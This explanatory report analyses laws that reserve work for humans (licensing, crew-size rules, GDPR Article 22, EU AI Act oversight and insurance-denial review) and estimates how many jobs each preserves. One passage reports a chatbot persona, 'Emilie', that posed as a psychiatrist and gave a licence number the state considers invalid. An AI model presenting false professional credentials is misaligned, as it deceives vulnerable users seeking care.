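# Jobs reserved for humans by law: licensing, human-oversight rules and limits on automated decisions

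## What the law reserves for people, and how that creates jobs

Laws in many countries require a person to do certain work, to be present while it happens, or to approve the result. Surgeons need a licence, airliners carry two pilots, and a company officer signs the regulatory filings. Legislators passed most of these laws when no machine could do the work, so the laws seldom made employers hire anyone they would not have hired anyway. Once AI can do the work, the legal requirement may be the only reason an employer still needs a person. How many people, if any, can such requirements keep employed?

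Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, sorted these requirements into five kinds:

- Who may act. An occupational licence is government permission, held by an individual, without which it is illegal to do a defined kind of work for others. A machine cannot qualify for one. Licences also catch people who rely on machines: a federal court upheld a North Carolina restriction on drone operators, on the ground that their maps and models amounted to surveying, which requires a licence there.
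- Who must be present. US freight trains need two crew members, while European railways have gone down to one.
- Who decides. Software may recommend, but only a person may issue the decision that has legal force. A doctor makes the final diagnosis even if an AI system summarised all the evidence.
- Who controls the machine. Automated systems do much of the flying on a commercial flight, and the law still requires a pilot and a copilot.
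- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers certify filings, and a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities) must supervise its trading algorithms.

These kinds of rule can overlap. An airline pilot, for example, holds a licence, has to be in the cockpit and controls the aircraft. But the kinds differ widely in how much employment they create. A signature rule requires one or two officers per company, however much of the filing AI prepared. A presence rule requires somebody on every train. A rule about who decides requires some of a person's time on each case, and the employer mostly chooses how much. A licensing rule alone limits who may do the work, but it doesn't set how many people are needed or how much one licence holder can do with AI doing the drafting.

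### Why the rules exist

Hardly any of these rules began as a defence against automation. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list the reasons for putting a person into an automated decision. The person may be there to catch errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, show respect to the people affected, take the blame, or slow the process down. The "warm body" role, near the end of their list, exists to protect the person's own job. The person fills it just by being present, and how well they contribute largely doesn't matter.

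Crootof and colleagues observe that advocates often present warm-body rules as error correction. Suppose a law requires a human at the wheel of an automated truck. If the human is there to catch mistakes, better driving software weakens the case for the law, and the legislature could have required better software instead. If the human is there because a union wanted to keep the job, the quality of the software doesn't matter, but supporters have to argue that keeping the job justifies costlier shipping and possibly more accidents. That argument is harder to win in public, which is presumably why advocates talk about correcting errors instead.

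There is good historical evidence on why states license occupations. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) dates the laws covering more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. States were more likely to license an occupation, and tended to do so earlier, if a mistake could seriously harm a customer, which fits the official rationale. Competition also mattered. During the mass migration from Europe, occupations that faced a larger influx of immigrant workers were more likely to become regulated. Across nine large professions, the probability that a state regulated the profession rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after practitioners founded a state association.

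Economists call the resulting alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that backed limits on alcohol, one from conviction and the other for profit. In the licensing version, as the blog Conversable Economist describes it, one party wants to spare customers harm and the other wants fewer competitors. So licensing has long protected jobs, but from competition by other people. An essay on the labour-law blog OnLabor concedes that American law lacks tools for making firms use humans where machines are better or cheaper.

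Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes a surge since 2025 in state bills that require a person somewhere in an automated process. The bills' usual stated aims are public trust, protection against machine error and keeping a "human element". Unions and labour advocates also value them as protection against job loss. Some bills list specific tasks that AI may not perform. In a 2026 Illinois bill on nursing, these include assessments, care plans and decisions to admit or discharge a patient.

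A Rhode Island law signed in June 2026 requires grocery stores to run at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts operating, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the trade publication Grocery Dive calls it the first statewide ratio of its kind. The grocery workers' union supported it, but even here the sponsors gave reasons other than protecting jobs, saying that self-checkouts can overtax workers and frustrate shoppers, especially older ones.

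### How many workers need a licence

Licensing has better statistics than the other kinds of rule. About 5% of American workers were in licensed occupations in the 1950s, and the figure is now between a fifth and a quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* puts the share of employed people with a licence at 21.6%, or roughly 35 million people. *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* (Cramer and Nunn, 2025) gives 22%, with little change since 2016. Some estimates are higher. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) puts the share at roughly 25% by the early 2000s, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that wants to cut licensing back, reports a rise from 5% in 1960 to 25% in 2020.

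Part of the gap comes from counting different things. The official survey asks people what licences they hold. Carollo and colleagues count everyone who works in a licensed occupation, which gives 23% for 2020, and they warn that this is not the share of workers who had a licence. Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of licensed jobs, about one in four.

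Including certifications also raises the official figure, from 21.6% to 24.0%, although private bodies issue them and nobody needs one to work legally. The LMI Institute, which publishes state versions of the same tables, points out that no survey question separates licences from certifications. Writers date the 5% figure variously to 1950, the 1950s and 1960. It is a reconstruction, because no survey of individuals goes back that far.

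New laws account for only part of the growth in licensing coverage. Carollo and colleagues estimate that coverage would still have doubled from about 6% to 12% even if states had passed no new laws after 1950, because employment shifted towards occupations that already needed a licence.

Licensing rates vary so widely between occupations that the average is a poor guide to which workers licences might shelter from AI. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technicians hold a licence, as do 59.8% of people in legal occupations and 48.3% in education. The share is only 8.9% among office and administrative staff, who number more than 16 million, and 6.4% in computer and mathematical occupations. Few clerks and programmers, whose work consists largely of text, data and code, would therefore have any such protection.

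### From a legal requirement to a number of jobs

How much employment does a requirement for a person create? For work that arrives as separate cases (claims, applications, diagnoses, loan decisions) the arithmetic is short:

workers needed = cases per year × share that must reach a person × hours per case ÷ hours a worker works in a year

In an invented example, an organisation makes ten million decisions a year, and each of its workers puts in 1,700 hours. Before automation, a person handles each case from start to finish in 30 minutes, so the work takes five million hours, or about 2,940 workers. AI then takes over the decisions, and the law requires some form of human review.

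| Arrangement (invented figures) | Cases per year | Share reaching a person | Minutes per case | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 10 million | 100% | 30 | about 2,940 |
| A person reviews every case | 10 million | 100% | 3 | about 294 |
| A person reviews only appeals | 10 million | 2% | 30 | about 59 |
| A person reviews every case, volume up tenfold | 100 million | 100% | 3 | about 2,940 |

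In this example, nine jobs in ten disappear even though a person must review every case. Each of those reviews takes three minutes. A review on appeal takes half an hour, but appeals support a fifth as many jobs.

The last row is the optimistic case. If automation makes decisions so cheap that people want ten times as many, three-minute reviews employ as many workers as the old system did. Whether demand would grow that much depends on the kind of decision. Demand for contract checks might grow tenfold if they were cheap, but cheaper pension processing would not increase the number of pensioners. If people reviewed only appeals, volume would have to grow fiftyfold to restore the same number of jobs. The work would also change. With three-minute reviews, a worker who used to settle two cases an hour would get through twenty, or 34,000 a year, which makes rubber-stamping (approving a machine's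 output without examining it) more likely.

The new state laws affect different terms of this formula. Khan asks whether a human is available by default or only on request, which affects the share. A 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, but not one that would approve it. A Kentucky law makes human review of public-sector decisions depend on the level of risk or the use. Other bills affect the hours. One in California would require the human reviewer of a hiring or firing recommendation to compile independent evidence about the worker, which takes much longer than reading a score.

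None of the measures in Khan's survey sets a minimum number of minutes per case. An early version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, came closest. It would have banned performance metrics that may pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. Without a rule of this kind, the employer controls the time spent on each case and has an incentive to reduce it.

A staffing rule works differently. It fixes by law how many people must be present or on duty, so the number of workers depends on the number of vehicles, sites or machines and the hours they run, not on how long each task takes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law requires one person on duty around the clock at each of 1,000 sites. Each site needs cover for 8,760 hours a year, so the rule supports about 5,150 workers at 1,700 hours each, even if AI leaves them only eight minutes of work per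 shift. There is some evidence from railways that such rules make employers keep staff they would otherwise cut. According to the regulation blog Notice & Comment, railways challenging the US crew-size rule in court complained of the labour cost of keeping two-person crews where they would otherwise have switched to one.

Employers can still reduce the staff they need by running fewer of whatever the rule bases staffing on, such as trains or machines. One long train needs half the crew of two short ones. In Rhode Island, a store running nine self-checkouts must staff three lanes, but only two if it switches off three of the machines.

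A law might preserve a role, the number of people in it, or their pay, and it can preserve one without the others. In the invented example, the role of human decision-maker survives every arrangement in the table, including the one that cuts the number of people in it from 2,940 to 59. Under that arrangement, a politician could truthfully say that a human still has the last word, even though 2,881 people would be looking for other work.

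Licensing can raise pay in an occupation while reducing the number of people who work in it. Hartley and Kleiner find that licensed workers earn 6 to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. Restricting entry is one way to produce that premium. The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that campaigns against licensing, estimates that the barriers may reduce US employment by more than 1.8 million jobs. The group is not neutral, but one would expect restricting entry to reduce employment. American medicine fits the pattern. Between 1980 and 2025 the population grew by 50% and first-year places in traditional medical schools by 34%, according to figures quoted by Conversable Economist.

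Staffing rules carry the opposite risk. They protect the number of jobs, but if a machine does the skilled work and the law requires only that someone be present, the employer has little reason to keep paying for skill. Khan reports the same worry about review jobs, where algorithms that replace a worker's judgement can lead to deskilling and eventually to lower pay. Rhode Island's ratio counts staffed checkouts but doesn't set cashiers' wages.

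## Licences and staffing rules: who may do the work and who must be present

Medical licensing laws have kept computers from practising medicine without mentioning them. A legislature defines a practice, such as diagnosing or treating illness, allows only licence holders to do it, and punishes anyone who does it without a licence. Getting the licence requires a degree, supervised training and an examination, conditions that only a human being can meet. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), nobody in California may practise medicine, or advertise that they do, without a valid licence. A company that let software treat patients on its own would therefore risk breaking the law.

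Some legal work is also reserved for licence holders, but the boundary is less clear. American states punish unauthorised practice (doing reserved work without a licence), but their definitions of practising law differ, and a case often depends on whether someone applied legal knowledge to another person's particular facts. England reserves much less work. Its Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including appearing in court and conducting litigation, and anyone may give most legal advice.

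The boundary can also move as machines improve. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a lawyer who sorted documents under tight instructions sought overtime pay, which US employers don't owe to people practising law. A federal appeals court ruled for him, reasoning in part that someone whose tasks a machine could do entirely is not practising law. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would end lawyers' exclusive right to do a task as soon as software could do it. But the court was applying North Carolina law to very mechanical work, so other courts may not take the reasoning that far.

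When the law requires a company to be audited, a qualified auditor must sign the report, whoever or whatever did the checking. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, give audit sign-off as an example of work that stays with people because regulation requires it. In routine bookkeeping, by contrast, they describe software that reads the invoices, reconciles the bank accounts and pre-fills the tax returns, leaving the accountant largely to validate and sign.

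### How much one licence holder can sign

Licensing rules seldom specify how many people must perform a reserved act, so one licence holder can sign for far more work. If AI cut the time needed for each set of accounts by 90%, an accountant who used to prepare and sign 100 sets a year could lawfully sign 1,000.

A hospital could also meet the requirements of California's newest law on the subject, AB 1979, with fewer clinicians who each see more patients, because the law's duties concern who exercises judgment. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider keeps independent professional judgment when AI informs care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. It also bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to a licensee.

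Some licensing regimes limit the volume of work one professional may supervise. Many US states, for example, cap the number of technicians per pharmacist. If the cap is four, a chain with 1,000 technicians on duty needs at least 250 pharmacists. But because the cap applies only to technicians, the minimum falls to 100 pharmacists if the chain replaces 600 technicians with machines. The cap would then allow pharmacists to be spread too thinly, which it was written to prevent.

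India's Companies Act comes closer to preserving jobs under automation. It bars an auditor from holding appointments at more than 20 companies at once, with exemptions for smaller companies. Because the cap limits the number of clients, it applies however little work each audit takes. A legislature that wanted licences to preserve jobs would need many more rules like this, and clients would pay for auditors' idle time.

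### What licensing does to entry and pay

*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, matched state licensing rules to survey data on American workers from 2015 to 2022. It found that licensing reduced the probability that a worker entered an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, which implies a baseline probability of about 9%. Fees and minimum requirements for age and education drove the effect. Licensing had no significant effect on whether workers left.

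*How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, used data on state regulatory restrictions from 2017 to 2022 to compare occupations within the same state and year. A 10% rise in restrictions on an occupation led to 3.3% higher hourly wages and 4.4% lower employment. If hours per worker stayed the same, total pay in the occupation would fall by a little over 1%.

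Neither study shows that a licence protects anyone against automation. Both datasets end in 2022, when employers had few machines that could do a licensed professional's core work, so the studies compare people who faced a licensing barrier with people who didn't. Licensing also makes labour scarce, which gives employers a stronger reason to automate any work the licence doesn't reserve. Testing whether licences protect against automation would require following licensed and unlicensed occupations whose tasks AI can do equally well, and checking whether employment held up better in the licensed ones.

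### The AI therapy bans

State legislators have begun to explicitly exclude AI from providing therapy, but counts of the states with bans differ. In April, a map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) showed enacted laws in Idaho, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah. In July, *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) compared six states and found outright bans in two, Illinois and Nevada. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The counts differ partly because several of the laws passed between April and June, and otherwise because the sources differ in what they count as a ban.

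Maine bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional provides the service, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Vermont applies much the same rule to companies, according to Digital Health Insights. Professionals there may use AI tools if they first review and approve the service. Rhode Island's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois forbids AI to hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bars companies from offering chatbots built to deliver mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000.

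Tennessee's law is much narrower. It covers AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). A chatbot that regularly discusses a user's depression without claiming to be qualified seems to fall outside it.

Colorado's law is closer to Tennessee's than the headline count suggests. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* restricts how licensed and other lawful therapists use AI in therapy. For everyone else, it bans only certain claims, such as the claim that an AI system provides psychotherapy or that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services. It also exempts tools for coaching, journaling, goal setting and even "therapeutic homework", provided they don't diagnose or treat disorders and do disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.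 Five of the seven laws therefore ban supplying AI therapy without a professional, while Colorado's and Tennessee's mostly regulate how companies describe their products.

Colorado's rule for therapists who use AI requires far more paid time than an ordinary licence does. AI may communicate therapeutically with a client only while the therapist takes part in real time, and the Act specifies that reviewing the conversation afterwards doesn't count. An hour of AI therapy therefore takes an hour of a therapist's time. Treatment plans are less protected, because AI may draft them if the therapist reviews and approves them, which could take minutes.

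California nearly joined these states. SB 903 passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Professional associations and the National Union of Healthcare Workers sponsored the bill, while technology companies, hospitals and the California Medical Association opposed it.

An early version of California's SB 903 would have barred anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducted it, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026). Legislators narrowed the bill, and the final text barred companies from purporting to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots and required professional review before AI made therapeutic decisions. Newsom still objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve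 routine screening results, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pushed for, and that both he rejected would have protected health care workers.

### How a chatbot gives advice without a licence

Licensing laws mostly apply to people who perform a defined service for someone else or present themselves as qualified to perform it. The maker of a general chatbot can avoid claiming qualifications and state in its terms that the answers are not professional advice. It is harder for the maker to argue that it isn't performing the service, since many chatbot conversations closely resemble counselling or legal advice. Its best argument is that it supplies information, as a medical handbook does, and the user decides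 what to do with it. People need no licence to treat their own headaches or represent themselves in court. The comparison with a handbook is weaker when the software answers questions about a particular person's symptoms or lease.

The American Psychological Association warned the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that chatbots may be escaping state licensing laws because they aren't human. The association wanted the prohibitions on unqualified people to apply to chatbots too.

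Pennsylvania is now trying something like that under its existing medical licensing law. Lopopolo reports that in May 2026 the state sued Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, for the unlicensed practice of medicine. An investigator posing as a patient had found a character called "Emilie" that presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave a licence number that the state considers invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. These facts help the state, but they also limit what a victory would establish, because a chatbot could give the same advice without inventing a licence.

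In legal services, too, regulators have found false claims easiest to attack. The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 order against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", was based on deceptive marketing. A suit against OpenAI comes closer to the harder question of whether a chatbot can practise law without a licence. The insurer Nippon Life alleged in March 2026 that ChatGPT had done so by helping a claimant try to reopen a settled case. If courts accepted that theory, licensing law would cover ordinary chatbot conversations.

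For now, customers can leave a licensed profession for a chatbot even while the profession keeps its legal monopoly. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 903 cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support. Some of them would never have seen a therapist, given the cost and the shortage of providers, so the figure doesn't measure lost work. Woebot, a chatbot designed to deliver therapy, closed its consumer app in 2025 after serving about 1.5 million people. The committee attributes the closure to federal rules on marketing authorisation and to competition from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. At least in this case, regulation burdened a product offered as therapy more than it burdened general chatbots.

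### Where regulators let machines in

Some governments have started to openly allow AI to do reserved work. Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends some rules for approved firms so that they can try new services. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could handle routine ones alone. The review therefore tests whether the system can handle routine renewals without doctors, and the paid work it creates for them is temporary if the system passes.

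A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go further and let an AI system prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration had authorised it and the state allowed it. Workman (2026), in *Automating Licensed Professions*, points out that a single deployment could do the work of many human prescribers. The bill was still a proposal when Workman described it in February 2026. Utah took the opposite approach to Nevada on therapy and lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI. A supplier that files a thorough safety policy with the state gets protection against claims of unlicensed practice.

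England has allowed AI into legal work by licensing firms that use it. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Clients approve each step, and named solicitors remain accountable for what the firm does. The firm needs very few solicitors to meet the requirement for licensed people. It may not displace many solicitors elsewhere, because businesses often write off small debts when a lawyer would cost more than the money owed.

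Utah's supreme court opened a separate sandbox for legal services in 2020. It allowed approved firms to have non-lawyer owners or to let non-lawyers and software provide some legal help. Tennessee's supreme court has asked for public comments on regulatory reform. Workman links this request to the same pressure for cheaper legal services, although the request doesn't mention AI.

### Staffing rules

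Staffing rules specify how many people must be present, which licences do not. US airlines must fly with at least two pilots, and long flights carry three or four so that they can take turns resting.

Europe's aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has studied a way to reduce that. One pilot would fly the cruise phase alone while the other rested, so a long flight could need only two pilots. The agency's study, published in 2025, concluded that with today's cockpits, nobody could yet show this to be as safe as current practice. A pilot flying alone has no colleague to catch mistakes. If that pilot falls ill, the other has to wake up and take over while still groggy. These findings protect pilots' jobs for now, but better cockpit automation could change the result of the safety comparison.

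The case for two people on a freight train is more contested. The Federal Railroad Administration adopted its general two-person requirement in 2024, with exceptions and a procedure for approving smaller crews. Europe's use of single drivers makes it hard to argue that every freight train needs two people, though supporters can point out that US trains are much longer and that a conductor can walk back along the train to deal with a fault.

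Bills requiring human drivers would have created a similar protection on the roads before driverless vehicles became common. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) reports that the governors of California and Colorado vetoed such bills for commercial delivery vehicles. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier bill on driverless trucks, as LAist reported. A human-driver requirement would have protected drivers more directly than their commercial licences do, because a licence governs who may drive a truck but gives an employer no reason to hire a driver for one that drives itself.

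A staffing rule is also easy to challenge because it is so direct. An airline or railway can work out what the second person costs on every trip, and it knows which regulation to oppose. The railroad agency proposed a crew rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 and later revived it. By contrast, someone who wanted to let machines practise medicine would have to deal with definitions of practice, prescribing laws, licensing boards and malpractice rules in 50 states.

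After Newsom vetoed SB 903, it was still illegal in California to practise psychology without a licence, or to market an AI product in a way that implied a licensed professional was giving the advice. When the bill covering delivery drivers was vetoed, they had no existing staffing rule to protect them.

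## Rules that a person must decide or be able to intervene

Licences and staffing rules protect few office workers, but data protection law covers many of the decisions those workers make. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant normally counts, while choosing which advertisement to show someone normally doesn't.

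Under the article's three exceptions, a firm may automate a decision completely if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must provide its own safeguards.

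An employer can therefore comply in two ways, which need very different amounts of labour. It can involve a person meaningfully in every case, so that Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can rely on an exception and pay people to handle only the cases where someone objects.

Companies may be tempted to fake human involvement by having an employee click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines in 2018, under which a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement was much more than symbolic.

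In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells lenders a score for each person's likelihood of repaying. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions, but the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time an applicant had a poor score. The Court of Justice also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, which binds firms even if nobody complains.

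Since the SCHUFA judgment, a lender can no longer keep its process outside Article 22 by having a loan officer who simply follows the score. The judgment creates work only if lenders respond by paying staff to weigh other evidence, and they have cheaper options, such as relying on the contract exception. The company SCHUFA responded that its scores were important to most customers but usually didn't determine the decision alone.

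### The proposed rewrite, and the UK's looser rule

The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are "necessary" for the contract. A rejected borrower can argue that automation wasn't, because a clerk could have made the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove that argument as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposed text allowed full automation for a contract whether or not a person could have made the decision. Supporters have a point, since a person could in principle make almost any decision, and a strict reading of "necessary" would leave the exception with almost nothing to cover. But the borrower's argument is one of the few legal reasons for a lender to keep staff on routine applications.

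Member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring of the article in an early compromise. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal. By May the Council had restored part of the restructuring. Recital 38 of that month's draft, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would let a firm automate a contract decision even if a human could also make it. The draft kept the customer's right to human intervention.

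Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the Council had moved the Commission's most useful clarification from the operative text to a recital, which explains a law but doesn't bind as an article does. He writes for a research centre that backed much of the Commission's reform. The Council's draft also restored the phrase "right not to be subject", which he thinks preserves the prohibition recognised in SCHUFA. If courts followed the recital, a lender could automate its ordinary loan decisions and employ people only to handle objections, but a court could instead read "necessary" more strictly.

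The May draft isn't the Council's final position. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors failed to agree on a later compromise on 7 October 2026 and settled their negotiating mandate on 21 October. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), and must then negotiate with the Council. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

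The UK has already loosened its limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, firms may make solely automated decisions with significant effects on people on almost any lawful ground, including the firms' own legitimate interests. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. Firms must tell people about such decisions, let them contest the outcome and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A British lender can therefore automate its initial lending decisions and use staff only for appeals, which is the arrangement that needs the fewest people.

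### The AI Act requires someone who can override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong). The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

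Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to be present or to make each decision, only that someone be able to override the system. The article's special rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, supports this reading. Under that rule, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which would hardly be needed if the article already required human confirmation everywhere. The rule has an exception for police, border and asylum work where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

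The two-person rule applies only to matches, which limits the work it creates. If a camera system scanned 100,000 faces and produced 20 alerts, staff would have to make 40 checks.

An employer can assign only so many decisions to each overseer, because one person watching thousands of hiring scores a minute can't interpret them correctly or notice their own automation bias. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Bauer describes them, adding a person who can't overturn the output also doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. But the Act sets no ratio of overseers to decisions. An inspector can check that a company appointed and trained someone, but it is much harder to check whether that person would spot a bad result. A company could plausibly defend using a small team that samples cases and can stop the system.

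Employers have no such duties yet. The high-risk obligations for listed uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. They also moved the date for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 22 already applies to many of the same decisions and will continue to apply afterwards.

### Judges and officials

Constitutions protect judges more firmly. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and the US Constitution lets federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour". The drafters of both clearly assumed that judges would be people. Some legislatures have now made this explicit. Italy's 2025 AI law reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The recitals of the EU AI Act state that final judicial decision-making must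 remain "a human-driven activity".

These provisions determine who decides, but they don't limit how much of a judgment software may draft. Congress separately fixes the number of American federal judgeships by statute, so a judge who finishes cases twice as fast doesn't cause a colleague to lose a post. Clerks and researchers have no equivalent protection.

Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice requires a human decision-maker in matters from pre-trial detention to parole. Khan classes it among the least demanding American provisions because it requires only human "involvement". A magistrate who adopts a risk score after looking at it for a minute has arguably been involved.

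Officials have less protection than judges, at least for routine work. Since 2017, German law has allowed authorities to issue a fully automated administrative act if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Calculating a tax bill from fixed rules can qualify, but deciding whether hardship justifies an exception to a planning rule can't. The tax code also requires officials to examine a "sufficient" number of randomly selected cases, without defining the term. These limits protect work that calls for judgment, but staff in a large benefits or tax office may spend most of their hours applying fixed rules.

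People can also choose private arbitration instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, which can be used only if both sides agree. The software analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. The association could later drop that review if its rules and the applicable law allowed. French law wouldn't allow that for domestic arbitration, because the code of civil procedure requires an arbitrator to be a natural person.

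### What a review involves: the case of insurance denials

American state legislators have worded these rules in many ways, which Khan groups into four types. Applying each type to the same insurance claim, one that software has flagged for refusal, shows how much the wording matters. The times below are illustrative.

| Khan's type | Example | What the worker must do | Time per flagged claim |
|---|---|---|---|
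| Simple human review | Virginia's criminal-justice law | Take some part in the decision | Seconds or minutes |
| Worker in command | A federal bill, the Right to Override Act | Be free to reject or change the output | Seconds or minutes, unless the worker objects |
| More weight for the worker's evaluation | A Washington bill on school discipline | Investigate independently and consider the context | Perhaps half an hour |
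| Protected functions | Texas's law on benefit denials | Make the decision without handing it to the software | The full time the work takes |

Worker-in-command laws do less for employment than their name suggests. The Right to Override Act would protect clinicians' professional judgment by letting them reject software's advice in a patient's interest. But a right to override creates paid work only when someone uses it, and workers who have to get through many cases quickly will seldom do so.

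The weakest provisions can encourage token reviews. Khan describes bills under which a company no longer has to disclose its use of AI once a person has reviewed the document, so a cursory look is enough to avoid disclosure.

A human review can take very little time. In ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a system at Cigna, a large American health insurer, that flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests on the bill. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process sped up payment for routine, inexpensive tests and didn't deny anyone care.

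At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, about a third of one doctor's working time over two months. If each had taken ten minutes, the company would have needed roughly 175 doctors, though a doctor's name would be on every refusal in either case.

The Washington law requires a physician to review every algorithmic denial. Specifying a physician matters because a physician's time is expensive, but the law gives much less protection against fast reviews unless regulators interpret "review" strictly. Texas's 2025 law goes further by barring automated decision systems from making denials, wholly or partly, though insurers may still use AI for administrative support and fraud detection. A Texas reviewer therefore has to reach the conclusion personally, which ought to take longer than confirming an algorithm's.

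Neither law requires a person to approve a claim, so refusing a claim can cost more than paying it. If a proper review costs $50, an insurer saves money by paying for a $40 test instead of contesting it. Patients would benefit, but some of the insurer's added cost would go to claims rather than reviewers' wages.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Legislators usually justify human review as a check on mistakes, but the evidence that it works as one is weak. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that variously restricted solely automated decisions, stressed human discretion or demanded meaningful human input. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the presence of a reviewer can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting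 an algorithm, that it was suitable and that the proposed oversight worked.

AI systems have improved a lot since 2022, so the old results are a poor guide to how often today's software makes mistakes. They are more useful for understanding reviewers, who have less reason to stay alert as errors become rare.

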